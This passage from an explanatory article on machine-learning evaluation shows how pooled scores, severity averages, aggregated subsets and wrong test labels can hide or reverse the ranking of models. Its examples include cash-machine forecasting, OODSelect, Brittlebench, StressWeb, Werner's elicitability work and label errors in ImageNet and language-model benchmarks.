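Even when the best method has the lowest pooled error, that figure can make its benefit look negligible. At an anomaly rate of 5%, WECA's pooled error is 0.34 points lower than that of ordinary training, but its error on the anomalous series alone is 6.13 points lower. Anomalies at cash machines also tend to occur together, because a payment outage or a local crisis affects many machines at once. An average rate of 5% over a year could mean 18 days on which every machine in a region is affected. On those days, the bank's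 forecasts would have an error of 37.91 with ordinary training or 31.78 with WECA, rather than the pooled 29.19 or 28.85.

The two separate scores support a weaker claim than Ekstrand and colleagues' conclusion that only WECA keeps accuracy on clean data while performing well under anomalies. Plain contrastive learning achieved 4.82 points of the 6.13-point improvement with no loss on clean data, so the weighting accounts for only the remaining 1.31. All three methods that trained on anomalies also had an advantage, because the test anomalies came from the same generator as the training anomalies.

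### Averages within the anomalous test set

Scoring clean and anomalous cases separately doesn't remove the problem entirely, because the anomalous score is itself an average. If a share $q_k$ of the anomalous cases has anomaly type $k$, and a method's error on that type is $E_k$, then

$$E_{\text{anom}} = \sum_k q_k E_k.$$

The shares $q_k$ can change the winner just as $p$ can. In the traffic tests with anomalous test data, Co-TSFA beat RobustTSF on every anomaly type except Gaussian spikes. But when the three types are weighted equally, RobustTSF has the lower average error, 0.579 against 0.617. Co-TSFA would win if spikes made up less than about 23% of the anomalies and the other two types were equally common.

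Averaging over severity levels raises the same issue. ImageNet-C scoring weights the five levels equally, as if the heaviest fog were as common as the lightest. Suppose one model has error rates of 10, 12, 15, 30 and 60% at levels 1 to 5, and another has 18, 19, 20, 24 and 30%. The equal-weight averages are 25.4% and 22.2%, which favours the second model. If 50, 25, 15, 7 and 3% of foggy days are at levels 1 to 5, the weighted averages are 14.2% and 19.3%, which favours the first.

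### Subsets where better models do worse

Differences are hardest to notice between groups of cases that nobody has labelled. A model may rely on a spurious correlation, a pattern that helps on familiar data but misleads elsewhere. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* gives the example of a model that has seen few pictures of cows on beaches and mistakes one for an orca because of the background.

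Models with higher clean accuracy usually do better under shift, though one might expect the opposite if such patterns were common. Researchers have often taken this trend as a sign that spurious correlations rarely matter. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that the trend can come from averaging over very different cases.

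Suppose a shifted test set has 1,000 cases. Model A, which has the lower clean accuracy, gets 560 of the first 800 right and 80 of the other 200. Model B gets 520 of the first 800 right and 180 of the other 200. B is behind on the first 800 cases, by 65% to 70%, but its large lead on the other 200 puts it ahead overall, by 70% to 64%.

Salaudeen and colleagues looked for subsets like the first 800 with an algorithm called OODSelect, which works in four steps:

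1. Train hundreds or thousands of different models on the same training data. The number ranged from 710 to 4,200 per dataset, with different architectures, settings and starting weights.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on clean test data, and record which shifted cases it gets right.
3. Choose how many shifted cases to select, then search for the selection on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with clean accuracy across models.
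4. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in the search.

To write the third step as a formula, let $Z_{ij}$ be 1 if model $i$ gets case $j$ right and 0 otherwise, and let $s_j$ be 1 if the algorithm selects case $j$. Model $i$'s accuracy on the selection is $\sum_j Z_{ij}s_j / \sum_j s_j$. Trying every possible selection would take far too long, so the algorithm lets each $s_j$ take any value between 0 and 1 and adjusts the values gradually to minimise

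$$\text{corr}(a_{\text{clean}}, a_s) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2,$$

where $a_{\text{clean}}$ and $a_s$ are the models' accuracies on the clean data and the selection, after the probit transformation, and $S$ is the chosen number of cases. The second term, with weight $\lambda$, keeps the selection close to that size.

The table shows the largest subset in each test for which the correlation was −0.3 or lower. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

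| Test | Shifted cases | Correlation, all cases | Largest subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Toxic comments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Objects in a new photo collection | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
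| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife at a new camera site | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The chest X-ray models classified images by whether they showed any abnormality. They were trained on four collections and tested on a fifth from another institution. Models with higher clean accuracy did better on the whole fifth collection but tended to do worse on a selection of about three quarters of it. The correlations in the table come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives −0.60 instead of −0.46 for this selection, without explaining the difference.

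These subsets are the result of a deliberate search. Nobody defined the 55,000 X-rays in advance as a group of patients, and an algorithm that can choose freely among 71,433 images has many ways to find a selection that favours the weaker models. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore ran several checks:

- They used separate groups of models to select the cases, tune the search and report the result, so the pattern is not a quirk of the models used in the search.
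- Random subsets of 55,000 X-rays kept a correlation of 0.84, so taking a smaller sample does not by itself reverse the trend.
- Small subsets made up of the most frequently misclassified cases had correlations close to zero in most tests. Cases that are merely difficult or wrongly labelled would therefore not explain the negative correlations.
- On the X-rays, the correlation stayed negative, though weaker, when the models used for selection and those used for testing had entirely different architectures.
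- Subsets of different sizes, each selected independently, overlapped more than chance would produce.

They also report that rank correlations lead to the same conclusions. That is true for the X-rays, but in two of the seven tests, the rank correlation for the largest subset is positive. In those two, a minority of models with unusual accuracies may cause the negative correlation.

The X-ray subset differed somewhat from the full collection medically. For instance, one category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs was present in 68% of the subset and 61% of the full collection. This is some evidence that the subset is medically meaningful, but a seven-point difference describes only a small part of what distinguishes it. The checks also tested new models on the same selected X-rays, so they show that the pattern holds for new models, but not that a hospital could recognise in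 advance which of its own new X-rays would behave this way.

A negative correlation also doesn't show how large the accuracy gap is, since the better models may be behind by ten points or half a point. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the paper's authors, told MIT EECS that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". That is possible, but the correlations show a tendency across many models and don't establish that the best one comes last.

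The pattern may also depend on how a model learned. Salaudeen and colleagues tested general vision-language models, not trained specifically for these tasks, on the selected images. In every image dataset, the models' accuracies on clean and selected images were positively correlated, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers point out that this doesn't show the models are robust, because both kinds of image may be equally unfamiliar to them, or equally familiar if their training data included the public datasets.

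The study shows that a strong overall trend can coexist with a large set of cases where it reverses. In the abstract of their conference version, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the positive correlation "can be an artifact" of aggregation. In another version of the abstract, they write that it "is often an artifact", which is harder to justify from seven tests and a search designed to find reversals.

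### Changed rankings of language models and web agents

Reversals also occur between conditions that researchers choose before the test. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests in 15 ways intended to leave the correct answer unchanged, such as adding typos, paraphrasing or putting quotation marks around the prompt. A single alteration changed the ranking of six open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in 63% of cases. That figure counts every change in order, even between models with almost equal scores, and each result came from a single run, so chance probably explains some of the changes.

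The effect on the ranking depended heavily on the type of alteration. Without worked examples in the prompt, the average rank correlation (1 means the order stayed the same) was 0.91 for extra spaces around punctuation, 0.67 for added quotation marks and 0.63 for added blank lines.

Two models of the same family show what an average can conceal. The table gives their accuracy in percent, averaged over the six tests.

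| Model | Unaltered | Average of 15 alterations | Typing errors | Quotation marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-8b | 78.5 | 76.1 | 70.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen-4b | 75.7 | 73.4 | 66.4 | 68.5 |

The larger model, Qwen-8b, is 2.8 points ahead on unaltered questions and 2.7 points ahead on the average of the alterations, so it seems to be the better model in general. But with five quotation marks before and after the prompt, it falls 6.5 points behind. By the tie-point formula, Qwen-4b would be the better choice if more than 30% of the prompts arrived in that form and the rest were unaltered. Few users would type prompts like that, but faulty software might add the quotation marks to every prompt.

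In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found similar changes among agents that operate websites. They built ten websites with 149 tasks, such as filling in a form or changing a record, and ran each task under one clean and six perturbed conditions. Scripts checked how many of the intermediate and final goals each agent reached. The table shows the percentage reached under the clean condition, under two of the perturbations, and on average over all six. One of the two perturbations distorts the page layout. The other makes some buttons require a double click, and a notice on the page explains this.

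| Model | Clean | Distorted layout | Announced double click | Average of six perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 61.4 | 54.8 | 38.3 | 48.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 59.3 | 53.7 | 39.4 | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.5 | 45.7 | 31.6 | 41.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.5 | 49.1 | 29.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0 | 41.6 | 39.0 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 52.7 | 44.9 | 26.5 | 38.3 |
| GLM-4.6V | 46.7 | 38.3 | 20.8 | 33.3 |
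| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0 | 38.5 | 26.0 | 34.6 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 have almost the same clean score. With a distorted layout, GPT-5.2 is 7.5 points ahead, and with the announced double click, Claude Opus 4.5 is 10 points ahead. Over the six perturbations, these differences mostly cancel, leaving Claude Opus 4.5 ahead by 2.4 points. Someone whose websites often change their layout would choose differently from someone whose websites have unusual controls. Other changes in rank are too small to rely on. For instance, o4-mini drops from first on clean tasks to third with the announced double click, where only 1.1 points separate the top three.

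The averages that Bai and colleagues published also show how easily a pooled score can misrank models. For seven of the eight models, the average includes the clean condition and the six perturbations, an anomaly rate of 86%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the published 34.6 matches the average of the six perturbations alone. This inconsistency puts Haiku last, behind GLM-4.6V with 35.2. GLM-4.6V comes last if both averages include the clean condition, which raises Haiku to 35.8, or if both leave it out.

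### When a decision needs one number

A single score is useful in practice because a bank can use only one forecasting model for a given cash machine, and a table in which each method wins a different column doesn't settle which one. Fixing the score before the test also prevents researchers from emphasising whichever column favours their own method. It is difficult, though, to choose a score that suits the decision.

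If the anomaly rate is known, the pooled error at that rate is a reasonable choice, provided that an error costs the same in both kinds of case. Often it doesn't. A poor forecast on a normal day may leave some cash idle, while a poor forecast during a crisis may leave people without money. If one unit of error costs $k$ times as much on anomalous cases, the quantity to minimise is

$$(1-p)\,E_{\text{clean}} + k\,p\,E_{\text{anom}},$$

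and the odds at which two methods tie are $k$ times smaller. With $k = 10$, the tie point between WECA and fine-tuning falls from 72% to about 20%, and the one between plain contrastive learning and WECA falls from 6% to 0.6%. A bank that expected between 1% and 10% of its series to be anomalous would then choose WECA anywhere in that range. This shows that a decision may not require an exact anomaly rate, only a range that contains no tie point. The calculation is only as good as the value of $k$, though, and a report that uses one has to state it so that readers with different costs can substitute their own.

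If different users face different anomaly rates, researchers can plot the pooled error against $p$ and let each user read off the relevant value. This has a long history in statistics. *Robust Estimation*, a survey, describes how John Tukey studied normal measurements in 1960 after replacing a share of up to about 10% with measurements whose standard deviation was three times as large. If the original variance is 1 and the share is $p$, the variance of a single measurement becomes

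$$(1-p)\times 1 + p \times 9 = 1 + 8p.$$

In large samples, the variance of the mean grows in the same proportion. The variance of the median starts at 1.57 on this scale, 57% higher than that of the mean, but grows much more slowly. The two are equal, at about 1.80, when the contamination rate is about 10%. Because the anomalies here are in the data used to calculate the estimate, the line for the median is slightly curved and can't be drawn from its two end points alone.

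When the anomaly rate is unknown, another option is to score each method by its worst condition. In classification, worst-group accuracy does this by using the model's accuracy on the group of cases it handles worst. Pooled error changes linearly with the anomaly rate, so it is highest when the test data are either all clean or all anomalous. A method's pooled error therefore never exceeds its error in its worst condition, whatever the anomaly rate.

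Applied to the raw errors of the four cash-machine methods, this rule chooses fine-tuning, whose worst error is 31.50, on clean series. WECA's worst error is 31.78, on anomalous series. Choosing fine-tuning instead of WECA would lower the bank's worst-case error by 0.28 points but raise its error on normal days by 2.8 points. Dividing the lowest error in each condition by each method's error avoids this problem. For WECA, the ratio is 28.62 to 28.70, or 99.7%, on clean series and 30.69 to 31.78, or 96.6%, on anomalous series. When the rule compares each method's lower ratio, it chooses WECA at 96.6%, ahead of plain contrastive learning at 92.7%, fine-tuning at 90.9% and ordinary training at 81.0%.

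The idea comes from research on robust estimators such as the median. In 1970 and 1971, Tukey and colleagues at Princeton ran a large simulation study, published in 1972. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, recalls that it compared some 68 estimators in some 40 situations, which differed in sample size and in how often large errors occurred. Tukey mainly wanted to find compromise estimators that worked well across the whole range, from normal errors to very frequent large ones, even if each was second best in any given situation. Caso, in *Robust Estimation Techniques for Location Parameter Estimation of Symmetric Distributions*, found that such robust estimators had a higher guaranteed efficiency over a family of five distributions than the best estimator for any single one.

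Tukey later turned this aim into a score. *On Tukey's Polyefficiency* defines an estimator's efficiency in one condition as the lowest achievable error divided by the estimator's own error, and its polyefficiency as its lowest efficiency over a chosen set of conditions. Tukey usually chose three conditions: normal data, normal data with an occasional reading from a distribution ten times as wide, and data with very frequent extreme values.

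Randal (2008), in *A reinvestigation of robust scale estimation in finite samples*, applied this score to estimates of spread from samples of 20 readings. The ordinary standard deviation was 100% efficient on normal data but only 11.4% efficient when one reading came from the wider distribution. The biweight estimator, a robust alternative that gives distant readings less weight, was 89.4% efficient on normal data, 79.2% with one such reading and 86.8% with frequent extreme values, so its score is 79.2%, the lowest of the three.

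A useful property of this score is that it also covers mixtures of the chosen conditions. Let $u_i$ be the lowest achievable error in condition $i$, $v_i$ the method's own error and $a_i$ the share of condition $i$ in the mixture. Then

$$\frac{\sum_i a_i u_i}{\sum_i a_i v_i} \ge \min_i \frac{u_i}{v_i},$$

because a weighted average of the ratios can't be lower than the lowest of them. For the cash machines, this means that at every anomaly rate, the best of the four methods has an error at least 96.6% as large as WECA's. A bank could therefore choose WECA without knowing the rate and be sure of losing little, at least if the measured errors are accurate.

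For estimators, the guarantee applies to mixtures of whole samples. It covers a laboratory whose samples of 20 readings sometimes contain one wild reading and sometimes none. It doesn't cover samples with three wild readings, because a mixture of samples with one or none never includes a sample with three.

The score also depends on what counts as the lowest achievable error. In an earlier study of the same estimators, Lax had measured efficiency in two of the conditions against the best estimator in the study. Randal calculated the true optimum and found that, with one wild reading, Lax's reference estimator was only about 71% efficient. Lax's winner had a published score of 85.8% but scored 79.1% in the new simulations. The ratios for the cash-machine methods have the same weakness, since they compare WECA only with the other three methods. If a much better method exists, all four ratios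 are too high.

Worst-condition scores are also sensitive to chance. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80% on each of ten groups, and the test contains 50 cases from each. The lowest of the ten measured accuracies will be about 71% on average. With 5,000 cases per group, it will be about 79%. A model tested on many small groups will therefore look worse than an identical model tested on a few large ones.

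One unusual condition can decide which model wins. In Brittlebench, Qwen-4b beats Qwen-8b on worst-case accuracy, 66.4% to 62.0%, only because the alterations include padding with quotation marks. Without that alteration, both models do worst on typing errors, and Qwen-8b wins by 70.0% to 66.4%.

Experts may disagree about which conditions to test. Huber had to persuade Tukey to add a distribution with moderately frequent large errors to the Princeton study, because Tukey thought it was too close to normal to be worth including. A few months later, a senior statistician told Huber that the same distribution was too extreme to be of practical interest.

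## When the anomalies corrupt the correct answers

Separate scores for clean and anomalous data are useful only if the targets are correct. If a target came from a failed electricity meter, a model could have a large error even if it predicted the actual electricity use correctly.

Suppose a regression test has ten cases with true values 10, 20 and so on up to 100. Model A predicts 1 unit too high every time, and model B predicts 5 units too high. A clerk has entered the last value as 200 instead of 100.

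| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| MSE, true targets | **1** | 25 |
| MSE, recorded targets | 981 | **925** |
| MAE, true targets | **1** | 5 |
| MAE, recorded targets | **10.8** | 14.0 |

The one wrong target accounts for 99.9% of model A's MSE on the recorded targets. It makes model B look about 6% better than A, although B's real errors are five times as large.

More generally, suppose a share $p$ of the targets is too high by $\delta$, and a model predicts $b$ units too high everywhere. Its MSE is

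$$(1-p)\,b^2 + p\,(\delta - b)^2 = (b - p\delta)^2 + p(1-p)\,\delta^2,$$

which is lowest at $b = p\delta$. In the example, that is $0.1 \times 100 = 10$, so a model that predicts 10 units too high would beat a perfect one. Collecting more data with the same kind of fault doesn't help, because the test would still favour the same wrong offset.

### Elicitability and its breakdown

Werner (2024), in *Robust Statistics meets elicitability*, studies when a test can identify the best model at all. A loss function is strictly consistent for a quantity, such as the mean, if its expected value is lowest for the right answer and higher for every other. If $t$ is the right answer for the distribution $F$, this means

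$$\mathbb{E}_F[L(t, Y)] < \mathbb{E}_F[L(x, Y)] \quad \text{for every } x \neq t.$$

A quantity is elicitable if some loss function is strictly consistent for it. The mean is elicitable because squared error is strictly consistent for it when the variance is finite. The variance alone is not elicitable, so no loss function can fairly rank estimates of it, although some can rank joint estimates of the mean and variance.

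Because the definition concerns expected losses, the right model can be relied on to score best only on large test sets. Werner first illustrated this with clean data from a linear regression with 20 predictors. The average losses fluctuated on small test sets and settled on large ones, which had up to 900,000 cases. The true coefficients scored better than any fitted ones, however noisy the data.

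Werner then contaminated the training and test data. In 95% of cases, the target differed from its true expected value by a standard normal error, and in the other 5% by a draw from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean or variance. The true coefficients had almost the same MSE as coefficients fitted by least squares, and scored slightly worse at some test sizes, although a fair test should still favour the true coefficients.

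A larger test set does not solve this. Among 1,000 test cases, about 50 have Cauchy errors. Assuming a standard Cauchy distribution, the largest of these is typically around 46, and its square alone adds about 2 to the MSE, more than all the normal errors together. Among 100,000 cases, the largest is typically around 4,600 and adds about 210 to the MSE.

Comparing the models case by case does not solve it either. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the error in target $i$ and $d_i$ is the difference between the fitted and the true prediction, the fitted model's MSE exceeds that of the true coefficients by

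$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i^2 - \frac{2}{n}\sum_i \varepsilon_i d_i.$$

With normal errors, the second term shrinks towards zero as the test set grows, so the result is positive and the better method ranks first. With Cauchy errors, the second term does not converge, because an average of Cauchy draws varies as much as a single draw.

Werner repeated the experiment with least trimmed squares, a robust method that fits only the half of the training cases with the smallest errors, and got a similar result. Robust fitting can protect a model from bad training data, but it doesn't correct errors in the test targets. Researchers often decide whether they need a robust model by comparing its test loss with an ordinary model's. Werner argues that this comparison is unreliable when the test data are contaminated.

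The Cauchy distribution is an extreme choice. If the wrong targets have a finite variance, the MSE does converge as the test set grows, but it is lowest for a forecast equal to the mean of the recorded values. For the household whose meter records 0 on 5% of days, a forecast of 95 units would have a lower MSE than the correct 100. If the faults are as often too high as too low, the right model still has the lowest MSE given enough test cases, but the test has to be larger. When 5% of the errors are spread ten times as widely as the rest, the overall variance is $0.95 + 0.05 \times 100 = 5.95$, so the test needs about six times as many cases for the same precision.

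In robust statistics, the breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of bad cases that can move it arbitrarily far. One bad case can do this to a mean, while a median withstands any share below half. Werner similarly defines a breakdown point for elicitability as the smallest share of contaminated test data that can stop every suitable loss function from putting the right answer first. For an ordinary loss averaged over $n$ test cases, it is $1/n$, which approaches zero as the test set grows. Werner derives the same limit for some bounded losses, such as the share of pairs that a model puts in the wrong order. The limit is less worrying in practice for these losses, because one wrong pair among thousands can barely change the average.

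### Cleaning, trimming and bounding the test losses

If someone knows which cases have correct targets, scoring only those cases solves the problem completely. In Werner's simulation, this ranked the true coefficients first. With real data, wrong targets can look ordinary. For example, about 70% of standard Cauchy draws lie within 2 units of zero, as do about 95% of standard normal draws. These hidden errors probably do little harm in the simulation, because they are small and fall evenly on both sides. Targets that are all slightly too high would be just as hard to spot, but they would bias the score.

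The usual substitute is trimming, which drops a fixed share of the test cases, those with the largest errors, and averages the errors on the rest. Trimming 5% also ranked the true coefficients first. But if the dropped cases are chosen by each model's own errors, the models are scored on different cases. Suppose all ten targets in a test are correct. Model C misses nine of them by 1 unit and one by 20, while model D misses all ten by 2. Their MSEs are 40.9 and 4. Dropping each model's worst case changes the MSEs to 1 and 4, so C wins only because trimming removed its 20-unit error.

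Letting one reference model choose which cases to drop, then scoring every method on the rest, is fairer, although it favours methods that resemble the reference. Werner tested how well a reference model finds the bad cases in regression and classification. The contamination was crude, with some targets, or a tenth of the inputs in some cases, replaced by 50. Werner also set the trimming rate to the true contamination rate, which nobody would know in practice.

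The reference model found most of the bad test cases in some configurations and almost none in others. When the inputs were corrupted and there were 250 or 500 predictors, at least one bad case often survived in nearly every repetition. In one configuration, a robust reference model found every bad case in about 40% of repetitions, but almost never did so if Werner had trimmed the training data first. Attempts to identify the worst of several whole batches of data often did no better than guessing. Counting any surviving bad case as a failure is strict, since one with a small error hardly matters. However, the contamination was also much easier to detect than most real faults.

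Bounded losses keep every case but limit how much each can add to the score. A loss that stays constant above some error can fail to distinguish good models from bad ones. In Werner's example, the noise always lies between 10 and 20 units above or below the line, and the loss stops rising at 5, so shifting the correct line by up to 5 units does not change the score.

Werner also applied the arctangent to each squared error, so that the loss keeps rising with the error but never exceeds about 1.57. The true coefficients scored better on this loss in the simulation, where the errors were symmetric, but the wrong forecast can score better even on clean data. Suppose a shop sells no snow shovels on 60% of days and ten on the other 40%. The mean is 4, and a forecast of 4 correctly has the lowest MSE. But the average arctangent loss is 1.52 for a forecast of 4 and only 0.62 for a forecast of 0,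 so a shop that chose between them by this loss would stock no shovels.

Ranking by the median test loss instead of the mean puts models A and B in the right order, but a model that is perfect on 51% of cases and absurd on the rest has a median loss of zero. Werner adds that the median would need its own theory of consistent losses, which would probably still describe the contaminated distribution. There is also a risk of circularity, because a test that uses trimmed errors may have been designed to suit a method that minimises them in training.

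Absolute error, which was not among the scores in Werner's simulation, is often a reasonable compromise. For any target $y$ and predictions $a$ and $b$,

$$\big|\,|y-a| - |y-b|\,\big| \le |a-b|,$$

so a bad target can't change the comparison between two models by more than the difference between their predictions. Some bias remains if all the faults point the same way. If 10% of the targets are far too high and the rest vary normally, MAE favours a forecast 0.14 standard deviations above the true median. It also favours the median over the mean, which is wrong for the shovels.

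### Wrong labels in image tests

In classification, a wrong label can move the accuracy by only one case, so no single error dominates. The danger is that a model gets credit for repeating the annotators' mistakes. If a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, the measured accuracy is

$$(1-e)\,a + e\,r,$$

where $a$ is the accuracy on correctly labelled cases and $r$ is how often the model gives the same wrong answer as the label. With 10% wrong labels, a model with $a = 95\%$ and $r = 5\%$ scores 86.0%. One with $a = 92\%$ and $r = 40\%$ scores 86.8% and appears to be better.

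Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets. The rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST's handwritten digits to about 10% for QuickDraw's drawings. An algorithm flagged examples for which a model confidently predicted a class other than the given label. Five paid workers then checked each flagged example, or a sample of them for the two largest test sets. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged errors.

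For ImageNet this gave 5.8%, but experts also rejected 16% of the labels in a sample of unflagged images, which suggests a total near 20%. More than half of these extra errors were in images that also showed another class. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 images and accepted the original label if it matched any object they annotated in the image. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong.

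Correcting the original test sets left the models' rankings largely unchanged. Northcutt and colleagues found the reversals when they looked only at mislabelled images for which at least three workers agreed on a new label. The table shows each model's accuracy on the 1,428 such images in ImageNet and its rank among the 34 models.

| Model | Original, wrong labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
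| NASNet-large | 19.6% (1st) | 66.3% (29th) |
| ResNet-50, Keras version | 14.9% (9th) | 66.8% (28th) |
| ResNet-50, PyTorch version | 13.5% (20th) | 73.7% (2nd) |
| AlexNet | 11.1% (31st) | 59.0% (34th) |
| ResNet-18 | 6.5% (34th) | 82.4% (1st) |

Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the systematic errors in the training labels, while smaller ones resist them. The table only partly supports this, because the two versions of ResNet-50 have the same design but rank 2nd and 28th, and AlexNet, an old and weak model, comes last. The algorithm that selected the images and proposed the new labels relied on a ResNet-50, so the subset may favour models that behave like that network.

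To see when the reversal would affect a whole test set, the researchers randomly removed correctly labelled images, which increased the share of originally mislabelled ones. They scored every image against its corrected label. According to the paper, ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50 when this share rises from the original 2.9% to 9%. On CIFAR-10, VGG-11 overtakes the larger VGG-19 when the share rises by 5 percentage points.

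Neither crossing point is reliable. ResNet-18 leads ResNet-50 by 8.7 points on the mislabelled images. If those make up 9% of the test set, that lead could offset a deficit of only about 0.9 points on the other images. But ResNet-18's ordinary ImageNet accuracy is about 6 points lower than ResNet-50's, which would put the crossing nearer 40%. The CIFAR-10 result depends on 18 images, of which VGG-11 got 12 right and VGG-19 got 7.

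### Why hard test sets collect wrong labels

Researchers often build difficult test sets from images that existing models get wrong. A correct prediction is scored as an error when the label is wrong, so this procedure also collects mislabelled images. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect by running 66 classifiers on the relabelled ImageNet images. The labels were wrong for 11.1% of all the images, but for 61% of those that every classifier missed. Guo's figures imply that all 66 classifiers missed about a fifth of the mislabelled images, compared with under 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

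ImageNet-Hard is a published test set made in a similar way. In the half that comes from ImageNet, 32% of the images with a clear annotation have no correct label. The effect on measured accuracy depends on how the labels are corrected. Adding the new labels to the accepted answers raises the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. Accepting only classes that appear in the image, and excluding images that contain none, raises it only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because the model also loses credit for answers that matched a wrong label.

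Guo found smaller effects on rankings, with top-ten models moving by at most two places under the stricter correction. But on all of ImageNet-Hard, the corrections raised the average effective robustness of 22 image-text models from −3.7 to +2.1 points, from below the trend for ordinary models to above it. Some of those corrections came from AI judges that missed many errors. On the half that people had relabelled, the average rose from −12.5 to −8.4 points but stayed negative.

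Selecting examples that models get wrong doesn't have to ruin a test set if people check what remains. ImageNet-A's builders did this check, and one annotator who didn't see model outputs judged 10% of the labels wrong, about the same as in ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues suspect the rate is higher than in ImageNet. When two strong models agreed on an answer, it contradicted the label for 14.8% of ImageNet-A images, compared with 2.6% for the same classes in the corrected ImageNet. They treat the excess as label errors, but some of it could be mistakes that both models make on unusually hard images.

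Different rates of label errors in the two test sets can create a gap by themselves. If 1% of the clean labels and 10% of the anomalous labels are wrong, a perfect model will appear to lose 9 points under the anomaly.

### Corrected benchmarks for language models

Wrong answer keys matter most when models make few real mistakes. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples from fifteen older benchmarks by inspecting every question that any of several models got wrong. On SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, models averaged 18.8 errors on 300 questions. After the researchers removed or corrected the faulty questions, the average fell to 4.3, so 77% of the apparent errors had come from the benchmark. On GSM8K, another set of school mathematics problems, the share was 48%.

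The remaining errors were real and had been hidden among the spurious ones. For example, one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up the result of a division that was already a whole number. A developer who had dismissed the last few per cent of errors as label noise would have missed this.

Label errors have changed rankings much more in text-to-SQL, where an agent translates a question into a database query. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report errors in 52.8% of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev and 62.8% of those they could check in Spider 2.0-Snow. They then took 100 examples from BIRD's larger development set, corrected 48 of them and retested 16 agents. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while the previous leader fell to seventh. The rank correlation between the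 original and corrected results was only 0.32.

Some agents had lost points for correct queries, and others had gained points by making the same mistakes as the annotators, who had sometimes counted duplicate records. The experiment overstates the effect of the answer keys alone, because Jin and colleagues also rewrote 19 questions and changed some of the background information the agents received. With 100 examples, each score has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, so small changes in rank mean little.

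Errors also spread between benchmarks, because developers reuse old questions along with their answers. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looks for these errors with a statistical model of how a test-taker's ability affects the chance of answering each question correctly. Of the questions it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. Difficult, expert-written tests need checking too. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath that corrected 135 problems.

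### When an anomalous score is meaningful

A score on anomalous data is meaningful if someone has verified the targets, or if the anomaly is a real event that the method should predict. Artificial anomalies are usually easy to verify, because the researcher can keep the original value and score against it even if the injected fault overwrites the target. Verifying natural anomalies requires independent evidence, such as a second meter, a later correction of the records or annotators who don't see the models' answers.

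Checking a random sample is often enough to show whether the labels are good. If none of 300 randomly chosen labels is wrong, the true error rate is probably below 1%. The sample should cover both test sets, because a difference between their label error rates changes the measured gap in scores. Checking only the cases that one method fails is unfair to the others, because corrections can then raise that method's score but never lower it.

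A large lead can still be convincing if the researcher knows the share of wrong labels but not which labels are wrong. With a share $e$ of wrong labels, the true difference in accuracy between two classifiers can differ from the measured one by at most $2e$. This worst case occurs when, on the mislabelled examples, one model always repeats the wrong label and the other always gives the right answer. With 5% wrong labels, a lead of more than 10 points is therefore safe apart from sampling error, but if the lead is 3 points, the trailing model could be the more accurate one.

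When the anomaly is a real event, such as a run on a bank, the unusual target is correct and the test should measure the large errors. Trimming or bounding them would hide the failures that matter most to the bank. Whether a target is correct can also depend on what the bank wants to forecast. For example, a cash machine that is out of service records no withdrawals. That zero is the wrong target for a forecast of how much cash customers would like to withdraw, so it should not count. It is correct for a forecast of how much cash will leave the machine, though a model that sees only past withdrawals has little chance of predicting it.

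## What a method may know about the anomalies before the test

Suppose two classifiers recognise 70% and 78% of objects in foggy photographs. If the second was trained on thousands of foggy photographs and the first on none, the 8-point lead may come mostly from the training photographs rather than the method. Scores on anomalous data are comparable only if the methods had the same information about the anomalies.

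Information about the anomalies can reach a method in four ways. Developers may add similar anomalies to the training data, or use anomalous data to choose settings such as the learning rate. If the model is pretrained, its pretraining data may have included similar anomalies. Some methods adjust the model to the test inputs during the test.

### Training on the anomalies in the test

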